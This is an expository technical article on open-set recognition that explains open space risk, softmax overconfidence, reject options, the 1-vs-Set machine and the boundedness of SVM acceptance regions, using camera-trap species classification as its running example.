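# Open space risk and extreme value calibration in open-set recognition

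## Recognition when some classes were absent from training

Open-set recognition is the task of sorting inputs into classes learned from labelled examples and rejecting inputs that belong to none of them. Most classifiers are built on the closed-set assumption that every input belongs to one of the training classes. Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013) first formally defined open-set recognition in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. In one of their examples, a biologist wants to find a single species of fish and has pictures of that species and of some other things, but not of everything else the camera may record.

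A known class has labelled training examples, while an unknown class appears only after training. An open-set recogniser has to label inputs from known classes correctly and reject inputs from unknown ones. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) points out that novelty detection only requires flagging new inputs, not classifying the rest. Out-of-distribution detection is nearly the same problem as open-set recognition, but its researchers set up their experiments differently. According to *Managing the unknown* (Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues, 2023), they sometimes show the model outliers during training and usually take their unknowns from entirely different datasets, while open-set researchers split the classes of a single dataset into known and unknown.

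### A species classifier and a new species

Suppose a camera trap's classifier was trained on photographs of two animals, roe deer and red fox. A neural network turns each photograph into a vector of numbers. These vectors lie in a feature space, where the distance between two photographs can be measured. The classifier uses the vector to compute a score for each animal and returns the one with the higher score. If a muntjac, a small Asian deer that has spread through Britain, walks past, the classifier still returns "roe deer" or "red fox", as it would for any other picture. Training on more photographs of roe deer and foxes would not help, because the classifier would still have only those two possible outputs.

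Classifiers in daily use have longer class lists, but these are also incomplete. Fergus (2026) notes in *Standing on Open Shoulders* that DeepFaune, a European camera-trap model, has no class for the capercaillie or the curlew. An optional component sorts birds into coarse groups, so a capercaillie can at best be labelled a galliform. Fergus retrained the model on 28 British classes, which makes the list more useful to local conservationists but still leaves some species out.

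Large vision-language models, which match pictures to text, loosen the constraint but don't remove it. *TerraIncognita* (2025), a benchmark for discovering insect species, many of which remain undocumented, notes that such models keep a closed-set bias because users query them with a limited set of names. A model that writes its answer freely can go beyond those names. In *Scout*, Rastikerdar, Guan and Ganesan (2026) put a small classifier on the camera and send unfamiliar frames to a large model in the cloud, which names the species and supplies a label for retraining. On species outside the initial list, the system reached 53.7 to 59.1% accuracy, where a classifier with a fixed list necessarily scores zero. But the camera still has to detect that a frame is unfamiliar before sending it.

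### Why a linear classifier labels a whole half-space

The support vector machine (SVM) is the standard linear classifier and the starting point of the first open-set methods. Each training vector xᵢ has a label yᵢ, equal to +1 for roe deer and −1 for everything else. Training finds the weight vector w and offset b that minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example. A new input x gets the score f(x) = w·x + b and is classified as a roe deer if the score is positive. The constraint leaves an empty strip around the boundary f(x) = 0, called the margin. Its width is 2/‖w‖, so minimising ‖w‖ makes it as wide as possible. When no plane separates the groups, a soft-margin version allows violations but penalises them. Kernel versions replace the dot product with another measure of similarity and can produce curved boundaries. For several classes, one can train one SVM per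 class, each against all the rest.

Suppose the feature space has two dimensions. The roe deer nearest the boundary lies at (1, 0), the nearest fox at (−1, 0), a typical roe deer at (2, 0), and all other examples lie close by, each on the correct side of the boundary. The solution is w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so the score is the first coordinate. An input at (2, 1000) lies about a thousand units from every training example but scores 2, the same as the typical roe deer. An input at (1000, 0) scores 1000.

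The same holds in any number of dimensions. The points with f(x) > 0 form a half-space, everything on one side of a plane. Moving away from a roe deer at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged, and moving along w raises it without limit. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1.5 shifts the plane, but the accepted region is still infinite. Scheirer and colleagues attribute the problem to the margin, which constrains the space between the known classes but not the space beyond them. A one-class SVM with a linear kernel, trained on roe deer alone, also accepts a half-space. With many classes, the known classes divide the entire feature space among themselves, so every unknown input falls in a region assigned to one of them, as Barcina-Blanco and colleagues describe for closed-set classifiers in general.

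### Two error rates, and what known data reveal about each

The natural fix is to let the system reject an input. Let s(x) be a score, such as the largest class score, that is high when the input x looks like a known class, and choose a threshold τ. The system assigns a class when s(x) ≥ τ and rejects the input otherwise. The accepted region is the part of feature space where the system assigns a known class.

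A threshold introduces two kinds of error besides confusing one known class with another. The false rejection rate is the share of known-class inputs that the system rejects, and the miss rate is the share of unknown-class inputs that it accepts as known. Much of the literature follows the convention that Yang and colleagues describe, in which known inputs count as positive. The true positive rate is then one minus the false rejection rate, and the false positive rate is the miss rate. Raising τ can only shrink the accepted region, so it cannot lower the false rejection rate or raise the miss rate.

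Rejecting a known class and accepting an unknown one are rarely equally harmful errors. On Rastikerdar and colleagues' camera, rejecting a familiar animal wastes the energy of one upload, while accepting an unfamiliar one records the wrong species and means the cloud model can't use that frame to train the camera on the new class.

Known data are enough to estimate the false rejection rate. If the finished system rejects 50 of 1,000 held-out photographs of roe deer and foxes, the estimate is 5%, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. This works only if the held-out photographs resemble those the system will receive, which is a real restriction with camera traps. Rastikerdar and colleagues report that SpeciesNet, a global classifier with more than 2,000 labels, reached 93.7% accuracy at Serengeti sites represented in its training data but 69.2% at unseen sites in Nkhotakota,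 even though its labels included every species in the test. These figures are for accuracy, not rejection, but a false rejection rate measured at the old sites would probably also understate the rate at new ones.

The miss rate cannot be determined from the known-class data alone, however many photographs there are. With the same training photographs and accepted region, the species absent from training could all produce feature vectors inside the region, giving a miss rate of 100%, or all produce them outside it, giving a miss rate of zero. The known-class data would be identical in both cases.

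One way to measure the miss rate on unknown classes is to obtain examples of them. Scheirer and colleagues require this in testing, where the evaluator holds some classes back from training and treats them as unknown. The measured miss rate is valid for unknowns that resemble the held-back classes. The alternative is to assume something about unknown inputs. Scheirer and colleagues adopt a weak assumption, the principle of indifference, under which all labels, known and unknown, are equally likely at any point far from the training data.

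### Rejection for ambiguity and rejection for novelty

Classifiers that can decline to answer long predate open-set recognition. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to work by C.-K. Chow in 1957. Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1, a correct label has a loss of 0, and a rejection has a loss of c. If the most probable class has probability p given the input, choosing that class has an expected loss of 1 − p. Chow's rule is to reject when this exceeds c, which means when p < 1 − c. With two classes and c = 0.2, a case worked out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the system answers when one class has a probability above 0.8 and rejects otherwise. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 therefore lead to the same decision.

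Chow's rule handles ambiguity, which *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes from novelty. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model cannot learn the correct relation between inputs and labels, either because the classes overlap (a brown flank in poor light could belong to a roe deer or a fox) or because the model is too simple for the true boundary. More training data may not help in either case. Novelty rejection applies when an input is too different from the training data. Novel inputs typically lie outside the known classes, whereas ambiguous inputs typically lie between them.

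A novelty rejector can filter inputs before they reach the classifier, because it only has to compare them with the training set, whereas an ambiguity rejector needs the classifier's output. Hendrickx and colleagues note as a drawback that an independent filter cannot learn from the classifier's mistakes.

Chow's rule is optimal when the probabilities are correct and the list of classes is complete. The list is incomplete when a classifier trained only on roe deer and red foxes is shown a muntjac. The probabilities of "roe deer" and "red fox" still add up to 1, and if the muntjac resembles a roe deer much more than a fox, the probability of "roe deer" may well exceed a threshold of 0.8, in which case the rule accepts the muntjac as a roe deer.

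### Softmax confidence far from the data

Neural networks usually compute the probability p with the softmax, which divides each exp(zₖ) by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all K classes, where z₁, …, z_K are the class scores. The resulting values are positive and add up to 1. Because the sum includes only known classes, the softmax measures how high one known class scores relative to the others and has no term for inputs that belong to none of them.

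In the two-dimensional example, let the score for roe deer be the first coordinate and the score for fox its negative. A typical roe deer at (2, 0) receives a softmax value of 0.982, and so does the input at (2, 1000). At (10, 0), well beyond any roe deer in the training set, the value is 0.999999998. Chow's rule with c = 0.2 accepts all three.

Deep networks behave in a similar way under a mild condition. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from rectified linear units, which output max(0, t). Such a network divides its input space into finitely many convex pieces and is linear plus a constant on each. If an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, αx eventually enters one piece and never leaves it, because the pieces are convex and finite in number. From then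 on, each class score changes linearly with α. Unless two classes have identical weights in that piece, for almost every x the score with the largest slope exceeds the others by a growing margin, and the softmax value of its class tends to 1.

The scaling factor α need not be large. Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and searched for the smallest α at which ordinary networks reached 99.9% confidence. Over 10,000 trials, the median was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the magnified inputs exceeded the maximum pixel value and so were no longer valid images, but when they were projected back into the permitted range, between 98.7 and 99.9% of them still drew more than 95% confidence. Neither thresholding nor rescaling the softmax catches such inputs.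 In a radial basis function network, however, scores decay with distance from the training points, so the predicted probability of each of the K classes tends to 1/K far from the data.

Some researchers doubt that magnified noise is a good guide to practice. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) argues that low-dimensional pictures like the one above mislead, because deep networks filter their inputs for features relevant to the task, and an unfamiliar photograph tends to contain few of them. Measurements by Hein and colleagues on natural images partly support this. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a mean top confidence of 0.949 on its own test images, 0.800 on house numbers and 0.764 on photographs from CIFAR-100, which has other classes. Confidence dropped on unknown classes, so a threshold on it can reject some of them, but the drop was small and the softmax does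 not guarantee one.

Distance from the training data is an imperfect sign of novelty because an unknown class may lie close to a known one. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this with insects in *CUBE*, where an unknown local species can share wing shape, texture and colour with a known one. They measured separation by the AUROC, the probability that the system scores a randomly drawn unknown image as more novel than a randomly drawn known one. A current network trained only on the known species reached 96.7% when the unknowns were insects other than moths, 94.7% for non-local species and 92.9% for local ones. Their method, which also trains on images of auxiliary species as stand-ins for the unknown, raised the figure for local species to 95.8%. A muntjac may similarly resemble roe deer so closely that a limit on distance alone never rejects it.

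### Three kinds of promise

Designers of open-set recognisers make three kinds of claim about what their systems accept. A geometric bound limits how much of the accepted region lies far from every training example, a share that Scheirer and colleagues call open space risk. A fitted tail probability measures how extreme a new score or distance is compared with the most extreme ones in training, using a distribution from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, minima and threshold exceedances. A finite-sample bound caps the false rejection rate or the miss rate for a stated number of examples, under explicit assumptions about how those examples and later inputs arise.

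## Defining the risk of accepting inputs far from the training data

To limit how much a classifier accepts far from the training data, a designer needs a way to measure it. Scheirer and colleagues proposed a measure in 2013 as part of a formal statement of the recognition problem, and later work has largely kept their formula. But researchers have defined its terms in different ways, and a classifier that passes under one version can fail under another.

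### From ideal risk to open set risk

Scheirer and colleagues start from the error that a designer would most like to minimise. Let P(x, y) be the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y, with unknown classes among the labels. Let L(x, y, f(x)) be the loss when the recogniser f gives the label f(x) to an input whose true label is y. A correct label has no loss. The ideal risk is the expected loss over everything the system may meet:

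R_I(f) = ∫ L(x, y, f(x)) dP(x, y)

This integral cannot be computed because P is unknown. Researchers usually minimize the empirical risk instead, which is the error on the training examples. They also restrict f, for example by requiring it to be smooth, to keep the problem well posed. In open-set recognition, this substitute omits the miss rate, which cannot be measured from known-class data.

Scheirer and colleagues therefore relied on something else the designer knows, which is where the training examples of a class lie. Far from those examples, in open space, there is no good basis for assigning that class. Defining open space instead as the region where the class is not the most likely label would be circular, because finding that region is the recognition problem itself.

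For a single class, let f(x) = 1 where the system assigns the class and 0 elsewhere. Let O be the open space and S a large ball that contains both O and all the training examples of the class. The open space risk is

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Each integral is a volume, or more exactly a Lebesgue measure, which extends length, area and volume to any number of dimensions. The numerator is the volume of the part of the accepted region that lies in open space, and the denominator is the volume of the whole accepted region. A system that accepts 10 units of volume, 3 of them in open space, has an open space risk of 0.3.

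The definition relies on the principle of indifference between labels far from the data. Over an infinite space, this principle would require a constant probability density, which cannot integrate to 1. The ball S makes the space finite, so probability can be proportional to volume. Scheirer and colleagues call the result "only one theoretical possibility". It omits a loss function, class densities and class priors. They accept that including these terms could make the definition more precise, but this would require further assumptions, since nobody knows the priors or distributions of unknown classes.

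The full objective, which they call the open set risk, adds the empirical risk R_E with a weight λ:

minimise R_O(f) + λ R_E(f) over all f in a chosen family H

They measure R_E on examples of the class of interest and of the other known classes. They prefer to use the inverse of the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted inputs that belong to the class) and recall (the share of the class's inputs that the system accepts). A user can also cap either kind of error on the training set, although there may be no classifier that satisfies the caps. These caps do not bound errors on new inputs.

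The objective rules out acceptance far from the data, but only the restriction of f to H makes the system generalise to new examples of a known class. Suppose H contained every possible function. A system that accepted only a tiny ball around each training example of the class would then make no training errors and accept nothing in open space. Both terms would be as low as possible, but the system would reject nearly every new roe deer.

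### Where open space begins

The 2013 formula does not specify how far from the data open space starts. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, draw a closed ball of radius r around every training example and define open space as the part of S outside all of these balls. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), a review, traces this definition to the paper that introduced compact abating probability models, whose class-membership scores fall to zero with distance from the data. According to the review, the main difficulty of the theory is choosing O and obtaining a computable risk term.

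The open space risk depends heavily on the radius r. Suppose the training examples sit at the centres of the squares in a 10 by 10 grid, each square has side 1, and the system accepts every input inside the grid and none outside it. With r = 0.5, the balls around the examples cover 78.5% of the accepted area, so the open space risk is 21.5%. The risk rises to 80.4% with r = 0.25 and falls to zero with r = 0.75, although the classifier and the data are the same in all three cases. The definition does not fix r, so a reported risk means little unless r is reported with it.

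Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, define open space as everything outside the support of the training samples. They require only that the accepted part of it be bounded, meaning that it fits inside some ball of finite radius. Because this is a yes-or-no property, they don't need the ratio, r or S. The requirement doesn't limit the size of the accepted region, so a system that accepts everything within a million units of the nearest roe deer still meets it.

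In deep learning, "open space risk" sometimes refers to a training penalty rather than a volume. *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points* (2020) says that directly restricting open space is almost impossible because it contains so many potential unknowns. The method instead learns reciprocal points, which represent what lies outside each class, and limits the distance between them and the known examples. The penalty may help to reject unknowns, but it does not measure what share of the accepted region is open space.

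### The slab between two planes

The versions give different results on a simple example. The first method that Scheirer and colleagues proposed, the 1-vs-Set machine, adds a second plane parallel to the boundary of a linear SVM and accepts only inputs in the slab between the two planes. In the two-dimensional roe deer example, the slab might contain all points whose first coordinate lies between 1 and 3. It would then exclude the input at (1000, 0) but include the one at (2, 1000).

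Scheirer and colleagues analyse such regions by placing the training data in an inner ball and treating everything between it and a much larger outer ball as open space. A half-space then has a risk of about 1 − (inner radius / outer radius)^d in d dimensions, which approaches 1 as the outer ball grows. They conclude that the slab's risk is zero, citing a theorem that a slab of fixed thickness takes up a share of a ball that approaches zero as the ball grows. But this calculation divides by the volume of the ball. Their formula for risk divides by the volume of the accepted region, so the slab's risk should also approach 1.

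The table compares three accepted regions for an inner ball of radius 3 around the origin. The half-disc is the half-space cut off at a distance of 4 from the origin.

| Accepted region | Share of outer ball accepted, radius 100 | Share of outer ball accepted, radius 1,000 | Open share of accepted region, radius 100 | Open share of accepted region, radius 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space, first coordinate above 0 | 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 99.999% |
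| Slab, first coordinate between 1 and 3 | 1.3% | 0.13% | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| Half-disc of radius 4 | 0.08% | 0.0008% | 43.8% | 43.8% |

The slab resembles the half-disc in the share of the outer ball it occupies, but it resembles the half-space in the share of its accepted region that is open space. Only the half-disc keeps the same open share when the outer ball grows, because it lies wholly inside both outer balls. This is a good argument for requiring a bounded region, because otherwise the ratio depends on the designer's arbitrary choice of ball size.

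Scheirer and colleagues noticed that if the risk vanished for every slab, they would have no way to choose between slabs. They therefore fixed a large outer ball, for which the risk is proportional to the slab's thickness, and then minimised a substitute "without ever explicitly computing" the ratio. Later authors mostly reject the idea that the risk is zero. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) write in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* that the space a slab model assigns to a class "remains unbounded", so the open space risk persists. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) reaches the same conclusion. In their comparison of nine classifiers, Mendes Júnior and colleagues do not list the 1-vs-Set machine among those with a bounded region.

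The literature still describes the denominator in two ways. Barcina-Blanco and colleagues compare accepted open space with the whole measured space, and Geng and colleagues describe it similarly. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (Feng, Desai and colleagues, 2024) compares accepted open space with the region the system assigns to any known class. This extends the original formula to several classes.

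Dividing by the volume of the accepted region can make a cautious system look riskier than a lax one. Suppose 100 units of volume lie near the training examples. A cautious system that accepts 1 of them and 1 unit of open space has a risk of 50%. A lax system that accepts 90 of them and 10 units of open space has a risk of 10%, although it accepts ten times as much open space. Dividing by the volume of a fixed ball would reverse this ranking, but it would also make the slab look harmless.

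### Volume in many dimensions

Volume is also unhelpful when there are many features. Suppose the training data fill a ball of radius 1 and the system accepts a concentric ball of radius 1.1, so every accepted input lies within 0.1 of the region the data fill. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power d, so the open share of the accepted region is 1 − (1/1.1)^d. This is about 17% in 2 dimensions, 61% in 10 and 99.99% in 100.

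The feature vectors in the experiments by Scheirer and colleagues were far longer, with 3,780 numbers for one standard image descriptor and 86,400 for a face descriptor. In 3,780 dimensions, an accepted radius only 0.005% larger than the data's radius gives an open share of about 17%. Any system with a useful margin for new examples would have an open space risk of practically 1.

This undermines the trade-off in the objective. In 100 dimensions, raising the accepted radius from 1.1 to 2 increases the open space risk by only 0.00007. If the empirical risk is the share of training errors and λ = 1, avoiding one error among 1,000 training examples lowers the objective by 0.001, about fourteen times as much. Minimising the objective would therefore favour a ball of twice the data's radius if that avoided one training error.

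The problem remains with small balls around the training examples. In the grid example with r = 0.5, the balls covered 78.5% of the accepted region. In a 10-dimensional grid with an example at the centre of every unit cube, balls of the same radius cover 0.25% of the accepted region, even though a grid ten cubes wide contains ten billion examples.

A region can be bounded after the features are projected onto fewer dimensions but unbounded in the original space. If a designer keeps only the first coordinate in the roe deer example and accepts values between 1 and 3, the accepted region is a short interval around the training examples on the line, but it corresponds to the unbounded slab in the original plane.

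Bendale and Boult prove that a limit on open space risk in a linearly transformed space implies a limit in the original space. For projections, their proof treats a point as open if any open point of the original space projects onto it. When the projection is onto a line, this makes nearly the whole line open, including the places where the training examples land. They also warn that any remaining risk can grow exponentially with the number of dropped dimensions. A designer therefore cannot use the theorem to measure distances only after the projection and claim the same safety in the original space.

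### Rescaled features

A linear change of units that keeps all the dimensions does not affect open space risk, as long as the open space is converted too. For example, converting a length from metres to centimetres multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. A non-linear change, such as taking logarithms, can alter the risk because it stretches some parts of the space more than others.

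Changing the scale on which a feature is measured can change which of two systems has the lower open space risk, even if both make the same decisions as before. Suppose the only feature is an animal's estimated weight and the known animals weigh between 3 and 30 kg. System A accepts everything from 3 to 300 kg, which includes wild boar and red deer. System B accepts everything from 0.03 to 30 kg, which includes squirrels and rats. Open space is every weight outside the range of the known animals, and the risk is the open share of the range a system accepts. Measured in kilograms, the risk is 91% for A and 10% for B. On a logarithmic scale, A's accepted range spans two factors of ten, one of them open, so its risk is 50%. B's spans three, two of them open, so its risk is 67%.

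The principle of indifference gives different probabilities depending on which variable is assumed to be uniformly distributed. Philosophers call this Bertrand's paradox, after a puzzle about drawing a random chord across a circle. The probability that the chord exceeds a certain length is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on how "random chord" is defined. Scheirer and colleagues cite an article about this paradox, published by N. Shackel in 2007, when they make probability proportional to volume. The dependence is hard to dismiss for learned features, because a neural network rescales its inputs non-linearly and two networks trained on the same photographs will stretch the space differently.

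Boundedness is less sensitive to the choice of scale, but it can still change with it. A system that accepts every animal lighter than 30 kg has a region that is bounded in kilograms but unbounded in log weight, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as the weight approaches zero. Requiring a bounded region also excludes nothing when the feature space itself is bounded. Pixel values in a digital photograph have a fixed minimum and maximum, so every accepted region in pixel space is bounded, including that of an ordinary linear classifier. The same is true of features scaled to unit length.

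### Volume and the chance of meeting an unknown

Even with the features fixed, open space risk differs from the miss rate because volume counts every part of the space equally, while the miss rate depends on where unknown inputs occur. Whatever the units, B makes more mistakes than A at a site with many rats and no boar, and fewer at a site with boar and no rats.

A system with low open space risk can still have a high miss rate. If the feature vectors of muntjac all lie within distance r of some roe deer in the training set, a system can have an open space risk of zero and still accept every muntjac. A system with a risk of 99.99% might never err if no real animal produces vectors in the outer shell that it accepts. Because open space risk measures volume, deriving a miss rate from it requires an assumption about the distribution of unknown inputs, such as an upper limit on how densely they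 can cluster.

Defenders of the measure can reply that it is meant to rank classifiers and exclude those that accept inputs however far they are from the training data, not to estimate an error rate. Scheirer and colleagues present the ratio as something to minimise, and Geng and colleagues describe it as qualitative because quantitative analysis is difficult when unknown classes are absent from training.

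Bendale and Boult show that a threshold on a sum of scores, each of which falls with distance from known examples, can reduce the open space risk to zero. They add that their theorems are "not a license to claim" the same for every algorithm that rejects inputs. Rejecting inputs close to the plane of a linear SVM does not reduce the risk to zero, because the accepted region far from the plane is still infinite. Thresholding the output of a convolutional network does not either. These results are useful and can be reached without computing a volume, but they are little guide to accuracy. Bendale and Boult concede that a zero-risk threshold may allow minimal or no generalisation to new examples.

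The ranking is reliable only in special cases. If one system accepts everything that another accepts, plus more open space, its risk is higher under any smooth, invertible rescaling, as long as both regions have finite volume and the open space is rescaled too. Cutting a large region off at a shorter distance therefore lowers the risk in any units. The ranking of systems that extend in different directions, such as A and B, depends on the choice of features.

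### The openness index

Open space risk describes a classifier. Scheirer and colleagues also introduced a number for the difficulty of a test, which they call openness:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

The target classes are those the system should recognise. When the three counts are equal, openness is 0 and the problem is closed. The square root makes the index grow gradually as classes are added.

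In Scheirer and colleagues' face verification experiments, the system trained on the same 12 people it had to recognise. When 30 people appeared in the test, openness was 1 − √(24/42), or 24%. With 94 people, it was 1 − √(24/106), or 52%. Openness would reach 90% with 2,388 people. They expect it to approach 100% in almost any unconstrained real-world setting, because the number of classes that can appear keeps growing.

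The openness formula can give a negative value when the system trains on more classes than it has to recognise. Geng and colleagues give an example with 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 testing classes, for which openness is −5%. They replace the number of target classes in the formula with the number of training classes, which gives 11%. Both versions give the same result for the face experiments, because the numbers of target and training classes are equal.

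Both versions count only classes. Scheirer and colleagues left out the number of training examples per class, reasoning that it affects a classifier's accuracy but is not a property of the problem. The index also omits how many test inputs come from unknown classes and how closely those classes resemble the known ones. If the known classes are roe deer and red fox, adding either muntjac or capercaillie to the test gives an openness of 11%, although the capercaillie, a bird, should be much easier to tell from a roe deer than the muntjac, another small deer. In a benchmark, the evaluator chooses the testing classes and so knows how many there are, but as Geng and colleagues point out, the openness of a problem is usually unknown in practice.

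## Building classifiers whose accepted region is bounded

A designer can often prove that a classifier's accepted region is bounded without computing its volume. For a support vector machine, the proof depends on the kernel (the function that measures how similar two inputs are) and sometimes on the sign of one number learned in training.

### One-class SVMs and the parameter ν

Schölkopf and colleagues introduced the one-class SVM in 1999. It learns from examples of a single class, such as m photographs of roe deer. Because there is no second class to separate them from, the origin takes its place, as Scheirer and colleagues explain. Let φ be the mapping that the kernel K applies implicitly, so that K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). Training solves

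minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νm)) Σ ξᵢ − ρ, subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The machine accepts an input x if w·φ(x) ≥ ρ. The term −ρ pushes the boundary away from the origin and towards the data, and the slack ξᵢ is the amount by which example i falls short of the boundary.

The parameter ν, which the designer sets between 0 and 1, caps the share of training examples that the machine rejects. Suppose the solution rejects k of the m training examples. Lowering ρ by a tiny amount ε while keeping w fixed raises the term −ρ by ε, but it also reduces the slack of each rejected example by ε, which lowers the objective by kε/(νm). If k were greater than νm, the net effect would be a lower objective, and the solution would not have been a minimum. So k/m is at most ν. With ν = 0.05 and 1,000 photographs, the machine rejects at most 50 of them. Raising ρ instead shows that at least a share ν of the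 examples lies on or outside the boundary.

With a linear kernel, φ(x) is x itself, so the accepted region is still a half-space, w·x ≥ ρ, whatever the value of ν.

The radial basis function kernel, K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), gives a different result. It equals 1 when two inputs coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart, faster if γ is large. The trained machine accepts x if Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, x) ≥ ρ, where the weights αᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. If d is the distance from x to the nearest training example, the sum cannot exceed exp(−γd²). Every accepted input therefore satisfies

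d ≤ √(ln(1/ρ) / γ)

For γ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, this distance is about 1.5. The argument holds only if ρ is positive. The radial kernel guarantees this because it makes every score positive, and at least one training example lies on or outside the boundary, where the score is at most ρ.

The cap on rejected training examples does not apply to new ones. As γ grows, the accepted region shrinks towards the training points. The machine can then accept all its training photographs but reject nearly every new photograph of a roe deer. Scheirer and colleagues cite earlier reports of such overfitting in image retrieval, where researchers chose kernel parameters ad hoc. They also cite reports that accuracy in document classification depended heavily on the kernel.

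For several known classes, one can train a one-class SVM for each and reject inputs that none of them accepts. The combined accepted region is bounded because it is a finite union of bounded regions. But each SVM is trained only on examples of its own class, so nothing in the training of the roe deer SVM keeps its region away from foxes, even if foxes are another known class.

### The two planes of the 1-vs-Set machine

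The 1-vs-Set machine can use examples of other known classes. It starts from a one-class or binary linear SVM and computes the score of every training example. Two parallel planes then enclose the roe deer examples, with the near plane at their lowest score and the far plane at their highest. A greedy search moves each plane inwards or outwards, one training score at a time, to minimise the sum of the empirical risk and a substitute for open space risk.

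Let t be the width of the slab divided by the width of the roe deer data, both measured at right angles to the planes. The substitute is

t + 1/t + p_A ω_A + p_Ω ω_Ω

The first term penalises a slab that is too wide, and the second penalises one that is too narrow. ω_A and ω_Ω measure the margin spaces around the near and far planes. The user sets their weights, p_A and p_Ω, which Scheirer and colleagues call pressures.

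The sum of the two width terms, t + 1/t = 2 + (t − 1)²/t, is smallest when the slab just fits the data (t = 1). The sum is then 2, and it rises to 2.5 when the slab is twice or half as wide as the data. Scheirer and colleagues write that when no other known class falls inside the slab, the penalty for narrowness moves the planes apart. The width terms alone cannot widen the slab beyond the data, because any widening from t = 1 increases their sum. The room for new roe deer must therefore come from the other terms or from a later step.

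After the search, each plane lies exactly on a training score. A refinement step then uses the pressures again to shift the planes relative to the neighbouring scores. If no training score lies beyond the far plane, which is common, that plane moves outwards by p_Ω times the width of the data, where p_Ω is 4 by default. If the roe deer occupy first coordinates from 1 to 3, the far plane moves from 3 to 11, and the slab becomes five times as wide as the data, assuming the near plane does not move. The width terms now total 5.2, so the default setting overrides the preference built into the formula. Scheirer and colleagues leave the pressures to the user, arguing that only the user can predict how open the problem will be.

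Whatever the pressures, the accepted region remains an unbounded slab.

Scheirer and colleagues tested the machine on photographs in 2013, using hand-designed image descriptors. They trained it on classes from the Caltech 256 image collection and took the negative test images from ImageNet. Each class in turn served as the class to recognise, in five rounds with different random selections of images.

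| | 88 classes | 212 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Training images of the target class | 70 | 30 |
| Other training images | 14 from each of 5 classes | 5 from each of 6 classes |
| Test images of the target class | 30 | 30 |
| Other test images | 435 | 6,330 |

They compared F-measures because accuracy is misleading when most test examples are negatives. A system that accepts one of 100 target images and none of 100,000 others is 99.9% accurate. In paired t-tests at the 5% level, the 1-vs-Set machines beat ordinary linear SVMs in all but one comparison, and the binary version also beat SVMs with radial kernels in all but one. In a separate test with 88 classes, only three of which were available as negatives in training, the binary version produced 8,129 fewer false positives than a linear SVM and 10,377 fewer than a radial one. On faces, the machines performed about equally well when the test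 contained only the 12 known people, but the 1-vs-Set machine did better when the test also included strangers.

The second plane probably helped, but the baselines were weak. Every SVM used its library's default settings, including the default γ. For one-class SVMs the default was ν = 0.5, so about half of the training examples lay on or outside the boundary. The 1-vs-Set machine starts from a slab that contains all the training examples, so some of its advantage over the one-class SVM may come from readmitting that half. The five rounds also reused the same classes, so the paired differences were not independent and the t-tests may overstate the significance.

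### The sign of the bias in a radial-kernel SVM

Scheirer and colleagues planned to extend their machine to radial kernels, which they described as having a bounded volume. Mendes Júnior and colleagues showed that for a binary SVM this depends on the bias. Such a machine accepts x as a roe deer if

f(x) = Σ yᵢαᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b > 0

where yᵢ is +1 for roe deer and −1 for everything else, and the weights αᵢ are non-negative. As x moves away from every training example, each kernel term vanishes and f(x) tends to b. If b is negative, f is negative beyond some finite distance, so the accepted region is bounded. If b is positive, f is positive beyond some finite distance, so the machine accepts everything farther away in every direction.

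Mendes Júnior and colleagues state in their theorem that the accepted region is bounded "if and only if" b is negative, which is slightly too strong. Their proof does not cover b = 0, where f approaches zero from above or below depending on the data. If foxes surround the roe deer, f can be negative everywhere far from the training data, and the region is then bounded even though b is zero.

The proof also gives an explicit distance. Let A be the sum of the weights αᵢ of the roe deer, and d the distance from x to the nearest one. Then f(x) is at most A·exp(−γd²) + b, so with a negative bias every accepted input satisfies

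d < √(ln(A/|b|) / γ)

For A = 10, γ = 1 and b = −0.1, the limit is 2.1. Changing b to −0.001 increases the limit only to 3.0, but keeping b at −0.1 and lowering γ to 0.0001 increases it to 215. The size of the limit therefore depends mostly on γ, although the sign of the bias b determines whether a limit exists.

Ordinary SVMs often have a negative bias already. Mendes Júnior and colleagues trained one SVM per class against all the others on 22 data sets and found a negative bias in 98.5% of the SVMs on average. When they trained an SVM for each pair of classes, the share was 50.3%. They explain informally that a single class is usually surrounded by negative examples when it is trained against all the rest. In a synthetic example with three classes, the class whose SVM had a positive bias formed a ring around the other two.

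A single positive bias makes a multi-class recogniser's accepted region unbounded, because the machine with that bias accepts all distant inputs. If each machine independently has a 98.5% chance of a negative bias, a 12-class recogniser has only an 83% chance of a bounded accepted region. A designer should therefore check each bias rather than rely on the average.

### Training for a negative bias

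The Open-Set SVM, which Mendes Júnior and colleagues first called the Specialized SVM, adds the bias to the training objective:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ + λb

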